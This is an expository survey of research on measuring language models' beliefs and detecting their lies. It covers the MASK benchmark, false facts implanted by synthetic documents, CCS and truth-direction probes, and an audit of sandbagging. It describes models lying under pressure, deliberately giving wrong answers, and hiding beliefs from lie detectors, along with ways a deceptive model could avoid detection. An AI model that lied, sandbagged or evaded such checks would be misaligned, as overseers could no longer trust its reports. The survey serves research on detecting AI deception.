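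A task can reveal a distortion only if the distortion affects the model's performance on it. A model that halves its stated odds of illness for every patient still ranks them in the right order, so it could use those odds to choose the 20 most likely to be ill without doing any worse. It would do worse if it had to use them to scan everyone above a fixed probability. A model might also accept a worse result to maintain the distortion. In an auditing exercise, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) found that black-box methods did not reliably detect deliberate underperformance by models built to hide it.

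The observer can also check the model's reports against outcomes. If the model reports a 20% chance of illness for each of ten unrelated patients and seven turn out to be ill, that result is about 340 times less probable at 20% than at 70%. The observer can then reject the reports but can't call them lies, because an honest model might have made the same mistake. Showing that the model knew better requires separate evidence, such as good decisions about the same patients. A model could also tell the truth about everything the observer can check and lie only about the rest.

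Keeping a false account consistent may take effort. Reporting 20% instead of 70% is easy, but an invented life story has many details that must fit together. *PICon* (2026) describes a system for questioning AI personas about such details. The questioner, itself a model, is instructed to assume that the persona's memories are fabricated. If the persona claims to have a job, the questioner must eventually ask for the company, the job title, the manager's name, the office location and the route to work. The system looks for contradictions and for claims about things that don't exist.

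A model has more trouble keeping invented details consistent across separate conversations, because it can't see what it said before. If it picks each of three details at random from ten possibilities, only about one pair of conversations in 1,000 will agree on all three. But disagreement doesn't prove that a model is lying, because honest models also make up details they don't know. A deceptive model can also avoid contradicting itself by staying vague or by working out each answer from the same false premise. I expect questioning a model in separate conversations to protect observers less as models improve, since the strongest models already keep their answers consistent with a single credence across many of them.

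### A reference belief from neutral questions

Researchers who study lying usually assume that a model lies only in some situations and answers sincerely in others. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) relies on this assumption. Each of its 1,500 examples has a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A "pressure prompt" gives the model a reason to lie about the proposition, for instance by asking for a press statement on behalf of someone who would benefit from the lie. Neutral prompts ask about the same proposition without that pressure.

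Ren and colleagues ask the neutral question three times. For yes-or-no propositions, they add two indirect questions about related details. Another language model extracts the definite answer, if any, from each response. If the neutral answers agree, the researchers treat the shared answer as the model's belief. If the answers disagree, or the model doesn't give one, the researchers record "no belief". They count a statement made under pressure as a lie if it contradicts the model's recorded belief, even if the statement is true. They don't count evasive responses under pressure as lies, or anything the model says when it has no recorded belief.

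This rule detects firm verdicts rather than credences. Suppose a model says yes to a proposition 80% of the time, independently on each occasion. All five answers would agree in only 33% of cases, so the rule would usually return "no belief" even if the model had a stable credence of 0.80. If a model answered at random, all five answers would agree in 6% of cases, and the rule would wrongly attribute a belief to it.

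Among ten models from 2024 and early 2025, the share of examples in which the model lied ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power gave more accurate neutral answers but tended to lie more. The scoring may explain part of that tendency. It counts a lie only where a model has a recorded belief, which requires consistent neutral answers, and larger models gave those more often.

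To check the labels, the researchers later asked GPT-4o, with the pressure removed, whether its earlier statement had been true. Its replies matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of cases, which is good evidence that many of the contradictions were not accidents. But if a model gave the same false answer under pressure and in reply to the neutral questions, the benchmark would record that answer as the model's belief and count it, at worst, as a mistake rather than a lie.

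### When a prompt changes the belief

Even if the neutral answers are sincere, the model may believe something else by the time it answers the pressure prompt. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that a prompt can change a model's belief instead of inducing it to lie. The model may also treat the prompt as a request to play a character. Ren and colleagues tried to avoid both problems by excluding prompts that were obviously fictional or claimed to present new evidence, but Smith and colleagues doubt that this was enough.

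They show the difference with a question about identity. They gave Google's Gemini a system prompt, the instructions that come before a user's first message, stating that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini then claimed to be Qwen. It returned to its usual identity only after long questioning with convincing contrary evidence, or in response to contrived prompts that resembled attempts to bypass its safety training. When the system prompt instead said "Pretend you are Qwen", Gemini dropped the identity once it was told it could stop role-playing.

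Smith and colleagues conclude that the plain statement "You are Qwen" probably changed Gemini's belief. They reject the explanation that Gemini was merely obeying its system prompt, because the instruction to pretend did not have the same effect. But this difference doesn't rule out obedience. An obedient model told to pretend knows it has a role that it can stop playing, while "You are Qwen" doesn't mention a role. A model given that statement might keep claiming to be Qwen whether it believed the claim or was just following instructions.

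The same message to stop role-playing almost always made Gemini drop the characters in the MASK prompts. In one prompt, the model plays a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the scene like a short story, describing the agent's posture and racing pulse before the false reassurance. The benchmark would label this reply dishonest because it contradicts a fact in the prompt, even though a novelist doesn't deceive readers by writing a character who lies.

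Smith and colleagues also asked several Google models whether they would expect to see such prompts in real use. All but the small Gemma model rated most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than a comparison set of prompts from real applications. When asked what job the author of a MASK prompt probably had, Gemini 2.5 Pro very often named AI safety or machine-learning research. However, these questions draw attention to whether the prompt is realistic, so a model might not have had the same doubts when answering the prompt.

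Other tests of deception have similar ambiguities. In one, a model plays a trading bot called Alpha, which can trade on a confidential tip. Alpha's boss then asks whether it had inside information. If Alpha says no, the character has lied, but the model may assume that the real user wrote the story and knows the truth. In an early version of another test, a user asks a biology question, says that the correct answer will help build a weapon, and demands a single letter in reply. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then added that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. A model that wanted to deceive the user would be unlikely to say so. Smith and colleagues think a better explanation is that Gemma was trying to refuse while also following the format instruction.

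The choice of proposition can also make a dishonest response look honest. In a MASK example, a visitor asked whether a church's staff knew about any rodents in the building. The model admitted that they did, but made up claims that the animals stayed well away from the sanctuary and that a pest control company was already at work. The benchmark counted the reply as honest because the recorded proposition covered only whether the staff knew. When a language model judged whole conversations instead, its verdicts often differed from the benchmark's labels.

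Smith and colleagues think that asking an ordinary question in several wordings and checking that the answers agree is often enough to establish what a model believes. But if the model lies consistently, the observer has to rely on what it says in other contexts and assume that it believes the same thing in this one. That assumption can be wrong, because the contexts may differ in a way that changes the model's belief.

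Seeing a model's actions would help an observer, as it does with animals. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may know that it is misleading its owner, or may just have learned that whining opens the door. We could learn more by seeing whether it changes tactics when the owner is sceptical. But we can usually guess what an animal wants, and we know much less about what a language model wants, if it wants anything. In a plain conversation, a model can only make more statements, so Smith and colleagues favour studying agents whose actions can contradict what they say. They also suggest having equally capable models play games that reward lying. If a lie detector helps one player win more than half the time, it must be providing useful information, even if nobody has labelled any individual lie.

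*Telling FIBS* (2026) responds to this problem by targeting statements that a model believes to be false, whatever its motive for making them. Under one of its criteria, a model believes a statement if it predicts its training data well and could do so only by accepting the statement as true. This criterion doesn't rely on the model's answers, but it requires knowledge of the training data that outside observers usually lack. It also doesn't settle whether a later prompt has changed the belief. Researchers can reduce that doubt by checking a model's beliefs before they test for lies, and *Did you lie?* (2026) evaluates lie detectors on models with verified beliefs.

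### A model told to pretend

Researchers can test a method for measuring belief by applying it to a model that is only pretending to believe something. Lucassen (2025), in *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, used the false claim that honey spoils quickly because of its high sugar content. He tested whether Llama 3.3 70B accepted the claim with four behavioural measures: two kinds of multiple-choice question, open questions about honey, and a direct comparison of the true and false versions. The model scored 100% on all four when a system prompt told it to pretend the claim was true.

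Lucassen then looked for questions on which pretending would conflict with another goal. The new claim was that bleach is an effective sports drink, and the questions came from users who clearly intended to drink it. A model that only pretended to believe the claim might refuse to recommend bleach, while one that really believed it would recommend bleach as readily as an ordinary sports drink. Neither the model told to pretend nor one trained on documents containing the claim recommended bleach often. The model told to pretend had the highest score, 20%.

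This result is hard to interpret because the training may not have produced a belief. Lucassen suspected that the model had too little training, and a commenter suggested that some of the documents might have contradicted the claim. A willingness to cause harm also doesn't prove belief, since Lucassen found that DeepSeek's R1 would comply with harmful requests in a scenario that it identified as fictional in its reasoning.

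### How deeply a model accepts an implanted belief

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested implanted beliefs much more widely. They tried three ways of implanting 24 false facts of four kinds, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B.

The simplest way was prompting, in which the researchers had another model write 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact and kept the most effective one. They also used a form of model editing, which directly alters the parts of a network associated with a particular fact. The third way was synthetic document finetuning (SDF). For each fact, they generated about 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that described a world where the fact was true. They then trained the model on these mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

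The researchers tested generality with tasks that depended on the false fact without asking about it. If a model believes that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, for example, the belief should affect the code it writes for a smart oven, the safety rules it suggests for a bakery, and its rough estimate of the bakery's equipment maintenance costs. To test robustness, they told the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find errors in a text that contained the false fact, and had another model argue against the fact over four turns.

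Editing did poorly throughout. Prompting and SDF both did well on the indirect tasks, except with the most blatant falsehoods. But prompted models often abandoned the false fact when challenged, while SDF models usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent of it. Varying how long an SDF-trained Qwen model reasoned, up to about 1,200 tokens, had almost no effect on how often it endorsed the false facts.

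An observer who relied on indirect tasks would therefore conclude that a prompted model believed the fact, while one who relied on challenges would often conclude that it didn't. Even SDF models could be inconsistent in this way. One had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law and used the law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

When prompted models back down under challenge, Slocum and colleagues take this as a sign that prompting never changed the underlying belief. I think this is likely for blatant falsehoods, but the evidence is weaker for plausible ones. A prompted model's only evidence for the fact is the prompt, and someone who has learned a fact from one source should be ready to give it up when told that the source is wrong. An SDF model was trained on thousands of documents that support the fact. This difference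 in evidence could explain some of the difference in robustness, even if both models believed the fact at first.

The researchers also trained probes on the model's activations to separate ordinary true and false statements, then applied them to the implanted facts. For most facts implanted by prompting or SDF, the probes classified the false version as true and the true version as false. For prompting, this matched the results of the indirect tasks but not those of the challenges, so an observer with access to activations could have reached the same wrong conclusion as one who saw only answers.

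A stricter test on a smaller Llama model used probes trained specifically to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. Each probe was tested on a subject left out of its training. The table shows which SDF facts these probes could detect.

| Kind of false fact | Example | Detected after SDF? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | No |
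| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | In two of five cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly |
| Blatant falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Mostly |

Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that a probe could detect an implanted falsehood even if the model believes it. The synthetic documents used to implant the falsehoods contained more words that express surprise than ordinary web pages do, and a probe might detect traces of that style. The researchers tried to rule this out by also implanting true facts with synthetic documents and requiring the probe to classify those as true.

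### When researchers train against the measure

SDF requires a new round of training for every set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to make one model believe any fact placed between special markers in its system prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about many false facts, putting the relevant fact between the markers before each document. They then tested it on facts it had not seen in training.

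The main measure, the belief rate, is the share of responses in which the model acts on the fact without mentioning the markers or the prompt. It covers the model's written reasoning as well as its answer, so a response that includes "the provided facts state that" doesn't count. On simple questions about new facts, the rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. From 100 to 10,000 facts, the rate rose by about 0.1 with each tenfold increase.

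The model still mentioned the prompt too often, so Sutradhar and Roger added reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. They rewarded the model for acting as if the fact were true without ever naming the prompt as the source. The belief rate rose and, on some tests, matched that of models trained separately on each fact. But the reward was almost the same as the measure of belief, so the model might have come to believe the facts more deeply, or it might only have learned not to mention their source.

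Some of their unsuccessful runs show how much the measured belief rate can differ from what the model believes. With one setting, the model reached a belief rate of 1.0 because it almost stopped writing reasoning and so had little room to mention the prompt. An earlier version of the reward gave credit for indirect references to the prompt. The model then acted on the false facts 95% of the time, but it cited the prompt in 78% to 93% of those responses to direct questions.

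The final model did somewhat better on a test that the reward did not directly cover. When a user twice told it that reliable sources contradicted the fact, it still asserted the fact in 55% of conversations, compared with 47% before reinforcement learning and 0.6% for the original model. This suggests that the training did more than remove references to the prompt. However, a model that had learned to always side with the prompt would also keep asserting the fact.

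### Why they also looked inside

Sutradhar and Roger read the activations because they could not tell from behaviour whether the model believed the facts or had learned to go along with them. They used a Jacobian lens, which estimates how the activations in a middle layer would affect the model's final output and translates those activations into words. At each position in the text, they counted how many of the lens's top ten words expressed falsity, such as "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese.

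One set of readings came just after the model had processed the fact in its prompt, before it saw any question. The original model's average count was 0.534 for false facts and 0.007 for true ones. The model trained to accept facts in the prompt averaged 0.013 for false facts and 0.010 for true ones. A model trained by ordinary SDF on one false fact had a count of 0.006 for that fact but 0.324 for false facts it had not learned. While answering, the model showed similarly little sign of treating the fact as false, both before and after reinforcement learning.

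These readings are more trustworthy than the belief rate because the reward never depended on them. They could still be misleading if training changed how the model represents falsity, but the researchers refitted the lens to each trained model and got much the same results, so this is less likely. Training also reduced the count for false statements in the system prompt without the markers, from 1.74 to between 0.31 and 0.34, so the model may have become less critical of its system prompt in general. A lens that detects words about falsity could also miss disbelief that takes another form.

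The readings did not consistently predict which facts the model would defend. After reinforcement learning, the model was less likely to defend facts that had produced more falsity words (rank correlation −0.37), but before reinforcement learning the correlation was close to zero. A low count of falsity words is therefore evidence that the model isn't marking a fact as false, but not a reliable measure of how firmly it believes the fact.

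Implanting one belief can also change others. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite, were real. The original model's average probability that they were real was 0.008. The average was 0.343 for models trained by ordinary SDF on a single false fact, and 0.116 for the model trained to accept facts in its prompt. An observer who uses such models to test a method can't assume they otherwise match the original.

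After training, Sutradhar and Roger's larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on the facts in the prompt about 90% of the time, but at most 20% of its responses did so without citing the prompt. An observer who checked only whether its answers agreed with a fact would have mistaken most of this obedience for belief. For claims about the model's own situation, such as whether a scenario is real, they measured only changes in behaviour and did not say that the model believed the claims.

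## Reading beliefs from activations

Researchers with access to a model's activations can look for beliefs in them instead of inferring beliefs from answers. Most train a probe to separate true statements from false ones. If the model internally represents statements as true or false, such a probe might detect that representation even when the model's answers don't reflect it.

### Training a probe on labelled statements

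The method starts with statements whose truth nobody disputes. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, used 1,594 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them false. They ran each one through Llama-3.1-8B and recorded its activations at each of 32 layers, the successive stages of the model's computation. They took every reading at the final full stop, because a model processes text from left to right and has the whole statement available only there. Each reading is a list of 4,096 numbers. For each layer, they used 70% of the statements to find the weights w in

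log-odds of "true" = w · (h − μ)

where h is the reading for a statement and μ is the average reading over the training statements. The dot means that we multiply matching numbers and add up the results. The weights define a "truth direction" in the space of activations. The further a statement lies along it, the more confident the probe is that the statement is true.

The other 30% of the statements test the probe, but they are also about cities, so a probe could do well on them without detecting truth in general. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, who developed an early probe of this kind, used a harder test by training on five subjects at a time and testing on a sixth.

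Another check is whether the probe finds something the model learned. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers and trained four kinds of probe on statements about animals. They measured AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. The probes' AUROC was between 0.50, which is guessing, and 0.58. With the model's real weights, every probe had an AUROC of 1.0.

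### What the labels bring in

The labels record what the researchers know, which may differ from what the model believes. Suppose a model is mistaken about 100 of 1,000 statements. A probe that read the model's beliefs perfectly would get 100 labels wrong, and training would adjust the probe's weights to reduce those errors. If the activations also reflect how often textbooks repeat a claim, and this helps to predict some of the 100 labels, the probe will learn to use it. It would then predict the truth more accurately but the model's beliefs less accurately.

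Researchers can avoid some of this by using only facts that the model almost certainly knows. But such facts are also widely believed and often repeated, so the probe may learn to detect one of those properties instead of what the model believes. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) adds that there is no well-defined procedure for establishing what a model knows, as opposed to what we think it knows.

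Probes can predict different properties from the same activations. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) read activations just before models answered multiple-choice questions. They trained one probe to predict the option the model would choose and another to predict the correct option. The first had an AUROC of at least 0.995. With two options per question, the second scored 0.89 on common misconceptions, 0.95 on MMLU and 0.99 on school science. Only the labels differed, so a high score shows that the activations contain information about the labelled property, but not that this property is what the model believes.

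A probe's probability isn't the model's credence either. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, point out that training penalises the probe, not the model, for inaccurate probabilities. If true and false statements form two well-separated groups, the probe can learn to assign nearly 100% probability to every statement in the "true" group, including those the model considers only 80% likely.

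### Contrast-Consistent Search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), uses the rule that the probabilities of a proposition and its negation sum to 1. It turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the activations for both. It then subtracts the average "Yes" activations from each "Yes" text and the average "No" activations from each "No" text, so that the probe can't just detect the last word. Finally, it looks for the probe with the lowest average value of

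(q(E) + q(not E) − 1)² + min(q(E), q(not E))²

where q(E) and q(not E) are the probe's probabilities for the two texts. The consistency term, on the left, penalises pairs that don't sum to 1. A probe could satisfy it by returning 0.5 for everything, so the confidence term, on the right, penalises any pair in which neither number is close to zero. The confidence term alone would allow a probe to return zero for everything.

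| q(E) | q(not E) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If a model has a credence of 0.7 in E, a probe that outputs 0.7 for E and 0.3 for its negation gets a penalty of 0.09, while one that outputs 0.99 and 0.01 gets almost none. CCS therefore pushes the probe toward yes-or-no answers and discards the model's degree of belief, which we want to estimate.

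CCS, which uses no labels, gave the right answer 71.2% of the time across five older models and ten sets of questions. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time after a correction for bias, and probes trained on labels were right 83.7% of the time.

### What the loss cannot distinguish

The table gives the same total for 0.9 and 0.2 as for 0.2 and 0.9. Swapping the two numbers never changes the loss, so a probe that calls every true statement false and every false statement true scores as well as one that gets everything right. The same mirror-image ambiguity arose when an observer tried to recover hidden verdicts from three questions. Burns and colleagues resolved it in their tests by using whichever labelling was more accurate, which requires some known answers. They also suggest joining statements with "and". If half of all statements are true and we join them in random pairs,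 only about a quarter of the pairs will be true, so the verdict that becomes rarer is "true".

Conjunctions can help only if the probe has already found truth. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a probe can achieve a perfect score by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question contains an even number of letters. The probe returns 1 for the "Yes" text and 0 for the "No" text when a question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. Both terms of the score are then always zero.

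The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could express it, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They asked Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model, whether film reviews were positive, and added "Banana" or "Shed" to each prompt at random. Many of the CCS probes then learned to detect which word was present, and their accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. When the researchers instead inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion rather than the review's sentiment. They may have done this only by detecting whether Alice's word matched the answer at the end of the text.

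In a subtler version of the experiment, the prompt did not state Alice's opinion on the question. It included examples in which she answered correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answer about companies, although the probes differed only in their random starting weights.

The results of CCS seem to depend more on what is prominent in the activations than on the rule about negation. A standard method that doesn't use the rule, and only finds the direction in which the activations vary most, made much the same predictions. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, but the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge, as *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes.

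Levinstein and Herrmann got worse results when they applied CCS to LLaMA 30B with plain sentences and their negations. Their linear probes had losses of 0.002 to 0.004 but classified only 53% to 56% of the sentences correctly. The lowest possible score was 50%, since they always used the better of the two labellings. Some of their nonlinear probes had learned to distinguish the negated sentences from the plain ones, even though CCS subtracts the averages.

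### More probes and more propositions

Stricter rules might exclude some of these false solutions. *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) starts by linking CCS to projection, the smallest repair that makes a set of probabilities coherent. In the earlier example, projection lowered 70% and 45% by 0.075 each. Twice the sum of the squared changes is 0.0225, which equals (0.70 + 0.45 − 1)², the consistency term of CCS. The consistency term therefore measures the distance to the nearest coherent pair, and we can calculate a similar distance for any set of propositions.

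Hess and Levine propose training several probes, one for each of several layers, on several wordings of related propositions. The loss would include the distance from all their outputs to the nearest coherent set. If the propositions were about tomorrow's weather, the outputs would have to satisfy not only the rule for negations but also

P(warm or rainy) = P(warm) + P(rainy) − P(warm and rainy)

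They hypothesize that a model's beliefs arise from many internal rules of thumb that sometimes conflict, and that different probes would detect different rules. If the remaining distance were large, the model might have no belief about the matter, or it might have one that the probes missed.

When several probes give different probabilities for one proposition, the combined result depends on the choice of distance. One of the distances that Hess and Levine consider gives the average of the log-odds, and another gives the average of the probabilities. The earlier question of how to average answers therefore also arises for probes.

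It is also unclear what should replace the confidence term. If a model is sure that a coin is fair, every probe should return 50%, but the CCS term would penalise this. One option is to drop the term and use a distance that grows faster near 0 and 1. If each probe's log-odds contain noise with standard deviation S, Hess and Levine show that the average penalty for a proposition and its negation is then roughly

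S² × p(1 − p)/2

With S = 0.5, this is 0.031 at a credence of 50% and 0.011 at 90%. The penalty would make probes less likely to return 50% for everything, but also less likely to return 50% when that is the model's real credence.

Additional rules would probably exclude a property like "Banana", because random words attached to "warm", "rainy" and "warm and rainy" would soon contradict one another. But a consistent character's credences obey all the rules of probability. Farquhar and colleagues expect capable models to represent the beliefs of many people and groups, because this helps them predict text. We can't tell from coherence which of these sets of beliefs is the model's own.

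### Building a probability rule into the activations

In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) looked for degrees of belief rather than true-or-false judgments. They wrote 1,728 questions about dice, such as the probability of rolling a 5 on a six-sided die, and paired each with a question about the opposite event. They recorded activations from the last layer of the small model Gemma-2-9B as it processed each question.

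Zhu and colleagues then trained one network to compress these activations into ten numbers and another to rebuild the activations from them. The second network also had to produce the activations for the opposite question when the first number changed sign and the other nine stayed the same. Log-odds also change sign between an event and its opposite, so they interpreted the first number as the log-odds of the event. They didn't use the correct probabilities or the model's stated ones in training.

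The table compares this method with others on 480 new dice events. Incoherence is the average distance between 1 and the sum of the probabilities for an event and its opposite.

| Source of the probability | Incoherence | Correlation with correct probability | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the model | 0.137 | 0.73 | 0.093 |
| Stated, then rescaled so each pair sums to 1 | 0.002 | 0.71 | 0.101 |
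| Recovered from activations | 0.038 | 0.73 | 0.101 |
| Recovered without the sign constraint | 0.346 | 0.72 | 0.114 |
| Linear probe trained on correct probabilities | 0.854 | −0.13 | 0.465 |

The recovered probabilities were much more coherent than the stated ones but no more accurate. Rescaling the stated probabilities improved coherence at least as much, without access to activations. These results offer little support for Zhu and colleagues' suggestion that a model may lose important information when it puts a probability into words, especially since the recovered and stated probabilities had a correlation of 0.90.

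The linear probe fitted its training data almost perfectly but failed on new events. Each reading from this model contains 3,584 numbers, slightly more than the 3,456 training questions, so the probe could probably have fitted almost any labels.

The sign constraint leaves some of the same ambiguities as the model's answers. If a number changes sign between opposite events, its negative does too, so the constraint doesn't show which sign means "likely". Doubling the number also preserves the sign change, so the constraint places a credence of 50% at zero but doesn't determine how far from zero 90% should be. Zhu and colleagues set the scale by convention, using an assumption about how the ten numbers vary and a fixed conversion factor of 5. Another factor would have given different but equally coherent credences.

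### Negation and other failures to generalise

Probes trained with labels had also failed on negation. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on ordinary statements and tested them on negated ones, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and five of six probes did worse than chance. The probes still did poorly when the training data also included the un-negated versions of the test statements and 550 negated statements about companies. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had learned something that merely accompanied truth in the training set.

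*Truth is Universal* explains the problem and proposes a fix. The activations contain a general truth direction and a second direction whose meaning reverses when a statement contains "not". The values below are invented.

| Statement | General direction | Reversing direction | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | +1 | +2 | +3 |
| Paris is in Australia (false) | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Paris is not in Australia (true) | +1 | −2 | −1 |
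| Paris is not in France (false) | −1 | +2 | +1 |

A probe trained on only the top two statements can use the sum, which classifies those two correctly but gets both negated statements wrong. Training on all four identifies the direction to keep. A classifier built on this idea distinguished simple true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy.

Poulis and colleagues traced the two directions through Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained 38% of the variation related to truth and the general one about 10%. They were equal at layer 12, and the general direction dominated by the middle layers. In the table, the reversing direction follows the truth of the claim without "not", so the model may look up the fact before it applies the negation. Probes trained only on plain statements accordingly got negated ones backwards in layers 4 to 10 but classified them well in later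 layers. This early reversal can't fully explain Levinstein and Herrmann's results, because they used late layers.

Bao and colleagues attribute the failure to weaker models rather than to probes. They trained probes on plain statements in six subjects and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed in all six subjects for Llama-2-7B, but succeeded in four for Llama-3.1-8B and in all six for the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-70B. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a low standard, but the trend suggests that more capable models encode truth more consistently.

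Poulis and colleagues found other failures when they tested statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. A probe trained on these statements had an AUROC of 0.82, but one trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57. Probes trained on sums with one operation also did much worse on sums with two. The probes for these models therefore fall short of Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of uniformity across subjects. All four models tested had at most nine billion parameters, so probes may do better on larger ones.

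### A direction depends on its prompt

Researchers who use probes have to choose a wording too. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examines how much this choice matters for probes meant to detect a model's awareness of being tested. To build such a probe, a researcher puts the same tasks in prompts that announce a test and in prompts that suggest ordinary use, then takes the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of prompt. Noël wrote six prompts of each kind and combined them into 36 pairs.

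Two directions built from the same pair of prompts on different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Directions from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.37. The choice of prompts could reverse a conclusion. Among four Qwen models, larger models scored higher with 21 of the pairs and lower with the other 15.

Noël estimated the reliability of comparisons between the four models on a scale from 0 to 1. With one pair of prompts, reliability could not exceed 0.02, no matter how many tasks the study included. Adding more pairs could raise it to 0.54. As with averaged answers, adding wordings helps more than adding data for one wording.

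Noël didn't test truth probes, although researchers often build them in the same way. Poulis and colleagues compared truth directions from bare statements with directions from prompts that put the question "Is the following correct?" before the statement. For simple facts, the two were almost at right angles. Directions from differently worded instructions were much more alike, so adding a request for a judgment may change the truth direction more than rewording the request does.

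A probe trained on one kind of prompt can work on another even when the directions found for the two are at a large angle to each other. Suppose that true statements lie near the point (1, 1) and false ones near (−1, −1). The horizontal and vertical directions are at right angles, but each separates the two groups perfectly. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), probes trained on plain text still had AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.99 on statements in chat format. A researcher therefore has to test a probe on each new kind of prompt rather than just compare directions.

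### Truth, belief and the model's next answer

Averaging over prompts can reduce this wording problem, but probes also have an identifiability problem, because several properties can fit the same training data. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a simple case. If a model answers truthfully in every training example, the correct answer always matches the answer the model is about to give, so the labels don't determine which one the probe learns to track. When the model lied, the paper's probes from middle layers still tracked the correct answer, while those from later layers gave the opposite answer.

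A probe may also follow the beliefs of a character the model is playing. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters who reject established facts, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight probes they tested failed to flag the falsehoods reliably, particularly when the task was to separate correct from incorrect answers by the same character. Probes that only detected an unusual character would also struggle with that task.

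*The Truth Was Never Gone* recommends training on both truthful and deceptive examples, so that the model's answer isn't always the correct one. These examples still don't separate truth from belief, which would require examples where the model is sincerely wrong and researchers know what it believes. Researchers can try to create them by implanting beliefs, but must then confirm that the model holds those beliefs. *Did you lie?* reports that activation probes became much less accurate on models trained to hide their beliefs, which were verified by reading the models' written reasoning.

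## Direct comparisons of outputs and activations

A language model computes its outputs from its activations, so for any text the activations contain at least as much information as the outputs. But a probe extracts only part of that information, and asking the model a good question can reveal some of what the probe misses. Researchers have compared probing with questioning on ranking possible answers to factual questions, predicting whether a model's answer is right, and detecting lies.

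### Correct answers that a model never gives

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) asks whether models know more facts than they express. It uses pairs of answers to a question, one correct and one plausible but wrong. For any method of scoring answers, it defines a model's knowledge of a fact, K, as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher, averaged over all wordings of the question. The scores can come from the model's outputs or its activations, so we can use K to compare the two directly.

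One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. Volvo Buses makes the B58, a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table shows how three methods scored six answers for Gemma 2 9B.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
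| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Gemma usually answered "BMW". When the researchers showed Gemma each answer and asked whether it was correct, Gemma gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same probability, 98%, so it failed to rank that pair. These probabilities are also incoherent, because they add up to 196% for rival manufacturers. The probe ranked all eight pairs correctly.

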